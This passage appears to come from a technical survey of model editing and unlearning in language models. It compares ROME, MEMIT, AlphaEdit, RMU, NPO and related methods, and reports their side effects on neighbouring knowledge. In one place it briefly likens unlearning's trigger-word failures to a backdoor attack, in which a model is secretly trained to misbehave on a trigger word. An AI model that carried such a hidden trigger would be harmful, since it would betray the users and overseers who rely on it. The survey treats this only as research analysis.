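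Most of the difference came from the scoring. Earlier tests used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words of an answer and the model produces the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, so they missed anything false that followed. GRACE, which keeps edits in an added memory, fell to 1.2 percent mainly because the model wrote false information after the right answer. On CounterFact itself, realistic scoring lowered the average across three models from 96.5 to 55.7 percent.

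Yang and colleagues describe the side effects of these single edits as minor, but they measured those effects with unrelated questions, which would not reveal damage to other facts about the same subject.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that even a successful edit may not teach the model a fact. They edited a model to give English as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. When prompted with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it still answered "English". On Llama 3 with CounterFact edits, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98 percent of ordinary prompts and 69 percent of negated ones. When they edited with the negated sentence instead, the model answered the ordinary question with the word that sentence had ruled out 82 percent of the time. They conclude that editing creates a shortcut from a name to a word, much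 as an adversarial attack exploits a network's quirks.

In another test, a Qwen model was asked whether the edited statements were true. After MEMIT edits, it produced the new answer 93 percent of the time on CounterFact but called the statement true only 37 percent of the time. That is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the model may often have relied on the old fact when judging the statement.

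These results are serious, but they do not show the effect of a single edit, because each model had received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The nine methods also did not include ROME. The failure is not universal, since Llama 3 gave the new answer to at most 8 percent of negated prompts on one of the four datasets. The main results also lack a comparison with unedited models, which might handle negation badly too.

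Ye and colleagues argue, against critics of editing, that its effects do spread. They edited recent chat models with false facts and asked questions that combined the new fact with another one, as a user would in conversation. A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. ROME edits raised the average grade from 3 to 55 for Llama 3.1 and from 6 to 66 for Qwen3.5. After editing, 57 percent of Qwen3.5's answers got full marks and 24 percent got zero. In most of the correct answers, the model first recalled the edited fact and then reasoned from it.

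Older tests usually required an immediate answer, so the model could not reason in steps first. Some of the failures Cohen and colleagues found may therefore reflect weaker models and the test format. But the same edited models often still gave the new answer to unrelated questions about the subject. Ye and colleagues' main experiments also did not include negated prompts.

Ye and colleagues also offer a reason for this mixture of success and failure. An edit specifies the answer to one question, but many different sets of weights would give that answer and behave differently on other questions. The details of the editing method determine which set the model ends up with. One such detail is the learning rate in the search for *vₑ*. ROME and most of its successors use 0.5, which produces vectors far outside the model's normal range. When Ye and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 in MEMIT, the vectors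 returned to that range, and the model overfitted less than with MEMIT-LTI, which other researchers designed to reduce overfitting. Some of the damage to a subject's other facts therefore comes from a setting that is easy to change.

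## Making many edits in sequence

Keeping a model's knowledge current would take thousands of edits, each applied to weights that earlier edits have already changed. Side effects too small to notice after one edit can add up. Suppose each edit shifts the stored value of an unrelated fact by a small amount ε. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total after *T* edits is about ε√T, or 32ε after a thousand edits. If they all point the same way, the total is εT, or 1,000ε after a thousand edits. Near a minimum of the loss, damage grows with the square of the change, so it is proportional to *T* in the first case and T² in the second.

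Later edits also disturb earlier ones, because a newly edited fact is as vulnerable as any other. In methods that edit several layers, changing an early layer also changes the keys that reach later ones, so measurements of the original model's keys gradually become outdated.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time. The score on neighboring subjects fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT. MEMIT lost about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. With ROME, every new edit succeeded until the model abruptly broke, so checking only the latest edit would have given no warning.

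### Writing many facts at once

MEMIT reduces the interference between edits by calculating many of them together. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that MEMIT can handle sets of edits 100 times as large as other methods could. Mixing two kinds of fact in one set did no harm, since the result was close to the average for the two kinds edited separately.

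For every fact, MEMIT searches for a new value much as ROME does, then divides the change among several MLP blocks. In each block, the new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and their target values form the columns of V₁. As Nishi and colleagues write the formula, the change to the block's weight matrix *W* is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is the difference between the target values and the current ones. As in ROME, *C* summarizes the keys the model normally produces.

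ROME makes the edited key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. For a single fact with key *k*, MEMIT's formula moves the value only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to the new one, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. This fraction is close to 1 if the key consists of features the model rarely uses, and close to 0 if the key is very common. This may be one reason MEMIT succeeded less often than ROME when both wrote one fact at a time.

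MEMIT's joint calculation helps most when two new facts have similar keys. ROME would write one fact and then disturb it while writing the other, but MEMIT solves for a single change to fit both. This advantage disappears when the facts are in separate batches, because the formula has no term for edits from earlier batches.

### Keeping edits away from protected inputs

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds such a term, along with a stricter way to protect the model's existing knowledge. It collects the keys that the model produces on a large sample of ordinary text and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, called the null space of the sample. A weight change confined to the null space, however large, has no effect on the sampled inputs.

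In practice, AlphaEdit multiplies every update by a matrix *P* that removes any component outside the null space. It then chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to earlier edits, and the third penalizes large updates. The number λ sets the strength of that last penalty, which researchers call regularization.

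Protecting a sample of inputs can make an edit's side effects larger on inputs outside the sample. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and an edit must raise the output by 1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). The sample contains only (1, 0), but users will also send (0, 1). Without protection, the smallest weight change that achieves the edit is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output for (0, 1) by 0.8. Projecting out the protected direction leaves only the second weight free to change, so that weight must rise by 1.25, and the output for (0, 1) rises by the same amount.

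| Weight change | Edited input (0.6, 0.8) | Protected input (1, 0) | Unsampled input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Projected: (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The projection removes all the damage to the protected input but increases the damage to the unsampled one by more than half. The damage to the unsampled input grows as the edited input becomes more similar to the protected one. For an edited input of (0.995, 0.1), the projected change would be (0, 10), which moves the unsampled input by ten times the intended amount. The usefulness of a guarantee about the sample therefore depends on how complete the sample is.

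### AlphaEdit after 10,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran the method with its published code, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and closely matched the original results. On CounterFact, Llama3-8B assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99 percent of edited facts, but its specificity fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. *AlphaEdit* had reported nearly the same specificity after editing, 67.9 percent, so the original results already showed this damage, despite the method's guarantee about protected inputs.

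They then continued to 10,000 edits, past the 3,000 in the original tests. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer, and the second is specificity.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 / 89 | 99 / 69 | 49 / 49 | 69 / 53 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11 / 87 | 97 / 66 | 48 / 47 | 48 / 45 |
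| GPT2-XL | 22 / 78 | 100 / 66 | 49 / 51 | 48 / 52 |
| GPT-J | 16 / 83 | 100 / 76 | 48 / 51 | 98 / 62 |

Both scores depend on which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50 percent on each. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored at that level.

GPT-J recovers almost completely by 10,000 edits, which is strange because nothing in the procedure repairs earlier damage. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. If it is an artifact, the drop at 5,000 edits could be one too.

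Their tests of general ability offer a partial check, because they ran these after every 1,000 edits. On six standard language tasks, performance held up through about 3,000 edits, as *AlphaEdit* had found. Llama3-8B then declined on several of them after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the end. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT2-XL declined much less, though they started out weaker, so their scores had less room to fall. The smaller Llama3.2-3B collapsed on BoolQ sooner, after the first few thousand edits. Llama3-8B therefore seems to have a limit near 5,000 edits, but that limit may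 not apply to the method in general.

The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even though their scores for new answers and neighboring facts matched the published scores. The released code for generating text has a flaw that could cause this incoherence. Replacing that code fixed the output of the unedited models but not the output of the edited models, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine how much of the incoherence came from the edits.

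On newer models, the results after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits varied widely. In Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8 percent of the edits succeeded and specificity fell only 4 points, from 84 to 80 percent. In Gemma2-2B, only 45 percent succeeded and specificity fell 31 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP block. This step rescales the block's output, which breaks the assumption that a change to the weights adds directly to the residual stream. Phi-3's CounterFact results hardly changed, but they reflect the test setup more than AlphaEdit, because even before editing the model gave Paris and Berlin about the same probability where only one was right.

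### Projection or small steps?

The null space is probably not what makes AlphaEdit more stable than its predecessors. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the matrix *P* AlphaEdit computes for Llama-3 under its default settings is almost the identity matrix, which leaves an update unchanged. Only a few dozen of the thousands of directions had enough activity in the sample to count as occupied, and AlphaEdit left the rest open to editing. When they switched the projection off, the scores for new facts, rewordings and neighbors stayed nearly the same across most settings of λ.

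Changing λ, by contrast, had a large effect. With λ at 0.00001, a very weak penalty, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. With λ at 0.001 or more, the updates stayed bounded. AlphaEdit's stability therefore seems to come mainly from keeping each update small.

Yang, Fu and colleagues also made the projection remove more directions. Specificity improved, but the model learned fewer of the new facts and generalized them less well to reworded questions. They explain that the removed directions also carried information needed for the edit, much as the edited input in the example above lies partly along the protected one.

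This helps explain how AlphaEdit could lose 20 points of specificity on Llama3-8B despite its mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only the few directions that AlphaEdit treats as occupied, and the keys of neighboring facts may lie outside them.

### A measure of relative change

Ren and colleagues argue that the trouble lies deeper than any one method. They describe a layer's activations by their principal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. For *n* sample inputs, the typical size of the activations along direction *k* is σₖ/√n, where σₖ is the direction's singular value. If an edit moves the activations by cₖ along that direction, the relative change is

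Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

If an edit shifts activations by 0.02, Rₖ is 0.002 in a direction where they normally vary by 10, but 2 in a direction where they normally vary by 0.01. In layer 30 of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest, so the same absolute shift is that many times as large, in relative terms, along the weakest direction as along the strongest.

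The analysis assumes that activations vary very little in some directions ("dimensional collapse"), that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay roughly fixed as editing proceeds. Under these assumptions, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits if every edit pushes in the same direction.

Measurements on Llama 3.1 partly support the first assumption. The weakest directions are extremely weak, but in most tested layers the activations still effectively used more than three quarters of the 4,096 dimensions. The third assumption fails over long sequences because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

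A large Rₖ does not show that anything important has changed, because the model may make little use of a direction in which its activations barely vary. Ren and colleagues do not assume that such directions carry meaning. They found that a single edit often pushes Rₖ above 1 in many directions, yet most single edits leave general abilities intact.

To test the link to behavior, Ren and colleagues correlated Rₖ with performance over a sequence of edits. For MEMIT, the correlation was −0.96 with the share of edits that worked and −0.73 with locality. For ROME, both were about −0.9. For AlphaEdit, no correlation was statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence of causation, because Rₖ and the damage both increase as edits accumulate and would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

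### Editing weights or looking facts up

Their benchmark does not depend on the theory. They compared nine methods that train or change parameters with two that store edits outside the model. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters and checked some results on models with 13 and 14 billion. The edits came from ZsRE, from a set of false facts based on Wikidata, and from ELKEN, in which each edit is an event that changes several facts at once. They measured performance after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after applying the whole dataset. The models wrote out their answers, and a larger language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

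One of the two outside stores was SCR, a simple retrieval system. It keeps the new facts as text, selects the relevant ones when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt. These are the scores after sequential ZsRE edits to a version of Llama that had been trained to reason step by step:

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated questions | Follow-on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
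| No edits | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45 |

Ren and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. By that definition the unedited model would score 100, but its reported score is 15.5, so the column apparently counts correct answers. If so, the model answered about half as many unrelated questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit. That is a serious loss, but a smaller one than a locality of 8 percent would be under the stated definition.

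Retrieval beat every method that changed weights on both sets of single facts, and it came first in nearly all the tests with events. It led even after a single edit, averaging 57 across the four measures on the reasoning model, while the best weight-changing method averaged 26. Accumulated damage therefore cannot explain the whole gap. A model can evidently use a fact in its prompt more flexibly than one edited into its weights, as Cohen and colleagues also found.

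General abilities followed a similar pattern. After 10 edits with ROME, the reasoning model had lost about 3 points of accuracy on average across mathematics and other hard tests. After 100, its accuracy was nearly zero. AlphaEdit left these scores almost unchanged after 100 edits, but the model had trouble using the edited facts. It often started with the new answer and then reasoned its way back to outdated knowledge, or invented an explanation to reconcile the two.

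Retrieval makes each answer slower, because the system has to search its store and the model has to read a longer prompt. An edit to the weights takes longer to make but adds nothing to the time per answer. Retrieval also got fewer than half of the follow-on questions right. But storing ten thousand facts this way doesn't change the weights, so an engineer can correct or delete any one fact without affecting the others.

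### Methods that claim to stay stable

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several editing methods that they say avoid collapse. *FisherEdit* replaces AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on each weight separately:

λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to one weight, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. The penalty is larger for changing weights that strongly affect the model's answers. It approximates the curvature term of the loss expansion and, like *Optimal Brain Damage*, ignores the off-diagonal entries.

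After about 1,000 CounterFact edits, the method's average score over new facts, rewordings and neighbors was higher than AlphaEdit's by 1.1 points on Llama-3, 2.4 on Qwen2.5 and 1.4 on Olmo-3. Llama-3's perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. It is uncertain, however, whether the method protects neighboring facts better than AlphaEdit does. In the main run on Llama-3, its specificity was 75.7 percent and AlphaEdit's was 73.3, but when Yang, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random orders of edits, the averages were 73.9 and 73.8, though the method still handled reworded questions better.

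They also checked whether their measurements of the original model became outdated. After 1,000 edits, about three quarters of the weights originally ranked in the most important tenth still ranked there, and updating the measurements after every batch slightly lowered the scores. But AlphaEdit also works well past 1,000 edits, so the experiments do not show whether the new method would still work after 5,000.

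Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, take on a harder task, in which each edit is a passage of text instead of a single fact. They derive the least disturbance that an edit can cause. If the value for key *k* must change by *R*, then the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary inputs is at least

‖R‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

In the earlier example where *C* had 100 and 1 on its diagonal, changing the value for the common key (1, 0) adds a penalty of at least 100‖R‖², while the same change for the rare key (0, 1) adds only ‖R‖². ManiEdit therefore attaches the new text to tokens with unusual keys. It uses a soft penalty based on *C* to protect the model's original knowledge and a projection to protect earlier edits.

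After 500 edits with ManiEdit, a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on four of six general tests either fell by no more than about a point or rose slightly. Its accuracy fell from 70.4 to 64.9 percent on MMLU, and from 82.8 to 77.4 percent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With two rival methods, accuracy on most of the tests dropped to near zero after only 100 edits. In a longer run with ManiEdit, Llama3 reproduced the edited passages almost as well after 1,000 edits as after 500, but that run did not include tests of general abilities. All these results come from single runs.

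The ManiEdit results are also evidence against the conclusion that storing edits outside the model always works better. On reworded questions, ManiEdit beat three memory-based methods, including GRACE, on 17 of 18 measures. None of those three simply places the relevant text in the prompt as SCR does, so the comparison doesn't test the strongest form of retrieval.

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to edit a model's answers without changing its weights. A program searches each prompt for the names of edited subjects. When it finds one, a small added network generates a vector that replaces the model's own vector for that name at a middle layer. With 10,000 ZsRE edits in Llama 2, the model gave the new answer 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for MEMIT and 12 percent for AlphaEdit. The model also kept nearly all of its ability in mathematics,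 sentiment analysis and inference.

Much of that stability follows from the design, because the original model handles any prompt that mentions no edited name. Questions about other facts concerning the edited subjects are a harder test. On these, 74 percent of Llama 2's answers stayed the same with 10,000 edits, but Mistral's figure fell from 73 percent with 1,000 edits to 50 percent with 10,000. The small network also learned all the edits together, so the experiment shows that the method can store many facts but doesn't test adding them one after another.

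### Real updates

Nearly all of these sequences consist of false facts or questions selected for an older benchmark. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) uses a more realistic source, Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. An automated program periodically downloads Wikidata and compares it with the previous copy. Facts that changed become edits, and facts that stayed the same become questions for detecting spillover. Each new download extends the sequence in chronological order. A footballer who changes clubs twice would require two edits to the same fact, a case that a list of unrelated false statements never includes.

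*AKEW* (2024) contains a similar set called WikiUpdate, drawn from a September 2023 copy of Wikidata. It uses start dates to find facts that changed after April 2021, and takes the latest value as the edit. *AKEW* also contains sets of false facts, and the experiments with FisherEdit and ManiEdit took their edits from those. Their results therefore do not show how either method handles the updates a company would need.

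The AlphaEdit reproduction allows a rough comparison between true and false edits. On ZsRE, the unedited Llama3-8B already scored 37 percent on the answers the edits were meant to teach, which suggests that many of those answers were true. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, its score on unrelated questions rose from 32 to 33 percent. After 2,000 false CounterFact edits, specificity fell by 20 points. These results fit the prediction that false facts do more damage than true ones, but the ZsRE test for spillover is also easier, because it uses unrelated questions instead of questions about close neighbors of the edited subject.

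## Removing knowledge

Unlike an edit, unlearning usually doesn't specify a new answer to replace the old one. A developer who wants a chatbot to lose its knowledge of dangerous viruses doesn't care which wrong answers replace the right ones. Most methods therefore only require the model to do badly on the forget set, and they differ mainly in how they define doing badly.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest approach, gradient ascent, tries to reverse training on the forget set. In the usual form, the procedure minimizes

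(loss on the retain set) − λ × (loss on the forget set)

where λ sets how much forgetting counts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, first tried gradient ascent without the retain term. They tried to make a model forget 5 percent of the 200 fictitious authors whose biographies make up the TOFU benchmark. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. The forgetting score improved only briefly, because it measured similarity to a model retrained without those biographies, which doesn't write gibberish.

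They call this catastrophic collapse and trace it to the loss function. The negative log-probability of a text has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep increasing it indefinitely. In a simple classifier, the effect of one example on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Ordinary training raises p, so the updates shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers p, and as it falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the factor 1 − p grows from 0.01 to 0.99. The_examples the model has already forgotten therefore change the weights most.

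Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the forget term with the average of

(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the model's current probability for a text divided by its original one. This loss cannot fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, it multiplies each example's pull by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once the probability is a hundredth of what it was. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple model, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly. On TOFU, it gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

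### Pushing activations toward a random vector

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced a different method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. RMU picks one layer and a random vector *u* of length one, then minimizes

‖z − cu‖² on forget tokens + α‖z − z₀‖² on retain tokens

Here *z* is the activation vector at that layer, *z₀* is the same vector in the original model, and *c* sets how far the activations for the forgotten material should move. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers then receive almost the same meaningless vector for every token of a hazardous text. Dang, Pham and colleagues showed in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) that this makes the model less confident in its next token, so its answers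 become wrong or nonsensical. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and proposed a version that scales the push to the length of the original activations.

RMU minimizes a squared distance, which can't go below zero, so it has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. In Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

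That average masked sharp drops in accuracy on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science changed little. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the training procedure no information about the boundary between dangerous and ordinary virology.

The researchers had collected ordinary virology texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better without them, because they risked teaching the model the hazardous material again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU with a retain set from other fields lowered WMDP accuracy to 28.4 percent and left MMLU at 56.9. With a retain set from the same field, an improved version of RMU lowered WMDP accuracy only from 54.7 to 43.5 percent and left MMLU at 51.2, and standard RMU achieved even less.

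Suppose the layers that RMU changes produce the same activations for a hazardous sentence and a harmless one. One term in the formula then pulls those activations toward the random target, while the other pulls them back toward their original values. The best compromise moves them only 1/(1 + α) of the way to the target, or about 1 percent when α = 100. A developer therefore has to choose between damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary virology and leaving much of the hazardous knowledge in place, unless the method can first separate the two kinds of knowledge.

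Unlearning can also make a model fail on questions unrelated to the removed subject. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single word from the forget set can cause this. After the removal of hazardous virology, for example, a model might fail on a question about computer viruses because the question contains the word "virus". The paper compares this to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. Models unlearned with NPO have the same weakness. Adding small random noise to the activations on retain data during unlearning made the models less sensitive to such words.

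RMU may also remove more information than it needs to. The activations for a text reflect its language, grammar and topic as well as what comes next, and RMU pushes the activations as a whole toward one point. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a method that removes only the statistical dependence between the activations and the next token. Its analysis shows that a low RMU forget loss guarantees low dependence, so RMU also achieves this narrower goal, but it destroys more information in the process.

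*The WMDP Benchmark* warns that changing three layers may hide knowledge more than remove it. Knowledge that a model appears to have lost sometimes returns.

WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to virology was avoidable. Removing the same knowledge from models that store it differently is one way to test whether the model's structure caused the damage.

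### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7 percent of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set.

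The models differed only in how much of their training used a procedure that steers biology knowledge into a small part of the network (described in the section on making the change during training). The researchers used it for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps, then measured the distance between each model's activations for biology and for other subjects. By all three measures they used, more of this training produced more separation, with the biggest increase between 40 and 60 percent.

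They applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent resembles ordinary gradient ascent with a retain term, but gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. Its loss does not include the forget set at all.
- RMU works as described above.

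None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained. Each run stopped once the loss on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles, since further increases would only reflect general damage to the model.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models after equal forgetting, when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which increases perplexity by about 50%. The table compares how much the loss on other subjects rose in the most separated models and in the ordinarily trained one.

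| Method | Retained subjects | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times lower | slightly lower |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

The results for weight divergence are weak because the differences between models were within the margin of error. RMU did so little damage that differences on the adjacent subjects may have been too small to detect. On the retained subjects, it did about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence. The 20 percent model was also an exception, since under RMU it did about as well as the most separated models.

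Adjacent subjects such as medicine and chemistry were a hard test because no method trained on them, so nothing protected them directly. Separating biology from the rest of the network still reduced the damage to these subjects under weighted gradient ascent.

These results help separate the two sources of damage discussed earlier, an edit's aim and its means. The edits were meant to remove the same subject from all six models, so the aim should have done about the same damage to each. If the damage from weighted gradient ascent and RMU fell to a quarter when only the model changed, the aim can account for at most about a quarter of the damage in the ordinary model. The rest came from how that model stored biology and how the methods removed it.

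Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also change other properties of a model. For example, their procedure both separates knowledge of biology from other subjects and concentrates it in particular neurons, and either effect could make removal cleaner. The experiment does rule out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier studies of entanglement could not.

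### The damage falls on neighbors

Large language models also lose knowledge near the forget set first. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set separately from an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5. When they used gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on unrelated topics.

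The order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods, but the amount of damage varied greatly. NPO and another gentler method raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5 to 65 percent, so their side effects were smaller partly because they removed less.

Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics. The models still answered 52 percent of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly, down from 61 percent, so even a fivefold rise in perplexity doesn't mean the facts are gone.

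These figures compare each model with its original version, so they include any loss that proper removal would also cause. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) instead uses retrained models as the reference, and calls unnecessary damage near the forget set "localized collateral forgetting".

For linear regression, they derived how this damage depends on similarity. Each step of gradient ascent on a deleted example moves the weights along that example's feature vector x_f. This changes the prediction for another example x_q in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error is approximately

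k (x_q · x_f)²

where *k* depends on the number and size of the steps but not on x_q. For vectors of length one, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers 81 times as much extra error as an example with a cosine of 0.1.

They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and tried to remove what it had learned from half of the couch pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model classified correctly.

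| Model | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent scores only 1.3 points below retraining in the first column, but 33.1 points below on the couches it was supposed to keep. The edited model recognized slightly fewer of the retained couches than of the deleted ones, so gradient ascent had weakened the whole category instead of forgetting particular pictures. Influence unlearning, which estimates the deleted pictures' effect on the weights and subtracts it, came closer to retraining on the usual overall measures but had the same problem.

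The retrained model still recognizes 47.4 percent of the deleted couch pictures, about the same as for new ones. Dolgova and Stich argue that common methods cause damage because they aim for a different result from the retrained model's. For example, some assign random labels to the forget set, which teaches the model that a couch is just as likely to be a bus or a fish. Similar pictures share features with the deleted ones, so the error spreads to them. Extra training on the retain set can correct the model's answers for pictures in that set, but its answers for new couch pictures may still be affected.

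Their own method, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates what a retrained model would predict. It trains a small network on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, then uses that network's predictions for the deleted pictures as training targets. When they chose the retained pictures at random, the unlearned model recognized only 20.0 percent of the deleted couches, far too few. The method took about a seventh as long as retraining.

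Dolgova and Stich tested only image classifiers, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. The closer a retained text's activations were to those of the forget set, the more the model's output on that text changed. The paper's remedy is to train more often on the retained texts nearest the forget set.

### Protecting the neighbors

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, also focus on the neighbors, but they want the model to do as badly as possible on the forget set, regardless of how well a retrained model would do. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad groups, then tried to make it stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish. The other four kinds of fish were the adjacent retain set, and the remaining 95 classes were the remote one.

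A method called DELETE reduced accuracy on the training pictures of aquarium fish to zero and kept it at 98.4 percent on the remote set. But accuracy on the other fish fell from 100 to 3.6 percent. These fish are only four of the 99 retained kinds, so average accuracy on the retain set was still about 94.5 percent.

Cheng and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set, L_f, while holding the loss on the remote set, L_r, at its original value L₀. It minimizes

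−L_f + m(L_r − L₀) + (μ/2)(L_r − L₀)²

and increases the multiplier *m* whenever L_r is too high. This stage ignores the adjacent set, because protecting it here would directly oppose the forgetting.

The second stage restores the adjacent set. It follows the gradient that lowers the loss on the other fish, after removing any component that would change L_f or L_r. This resembles the projection in AlphaEdit, except that it protects average losses instead of individual inputs.

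An update can leave the average loss on forgotten images unchanged while letting the network recognize some of them again. Suppose two pictures of aquarium fish each have a loss of 4. If one falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 7.9, the average is still 4, but the network now recognizes the first picture. The researchers saw this happen, so they added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of losses. To compute it, they sort the losses from before and after the update, then average the squared differences between corresponding values. In this example the penalty is 3.9² ≈ 15.2.

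With both stages, accuracy on the training pictures was 0 percent for aquarium fish, 98.2 percent for other fish and 98.4 percent for everything else. On new pictures, accuracy on other fish fell only from 80.0 to 78.2 percent. Without the penalty, the network still recognized 18.9 percent of the aquarium fish it had trained on.

The method worked less well on photographs of faces in which the forget set and its neighbors differed only in age and glasses. On new photographs, accuracy on the forget set fell from 81.4 to 25.5 percent, but accuracy on the neighbors also fell by 15 points.

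It is doubtful whether the fish result counts as forgetting. Guessing among 20 groups would be right 5 percent of the time, so a score of zero is below chance. To label nearly every other fish correctly but never an aquarium fish, the network must still be able to distinguish aquarium fish from the rest. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably label many of them "fish", because it would have learned the group from the other four kinds.

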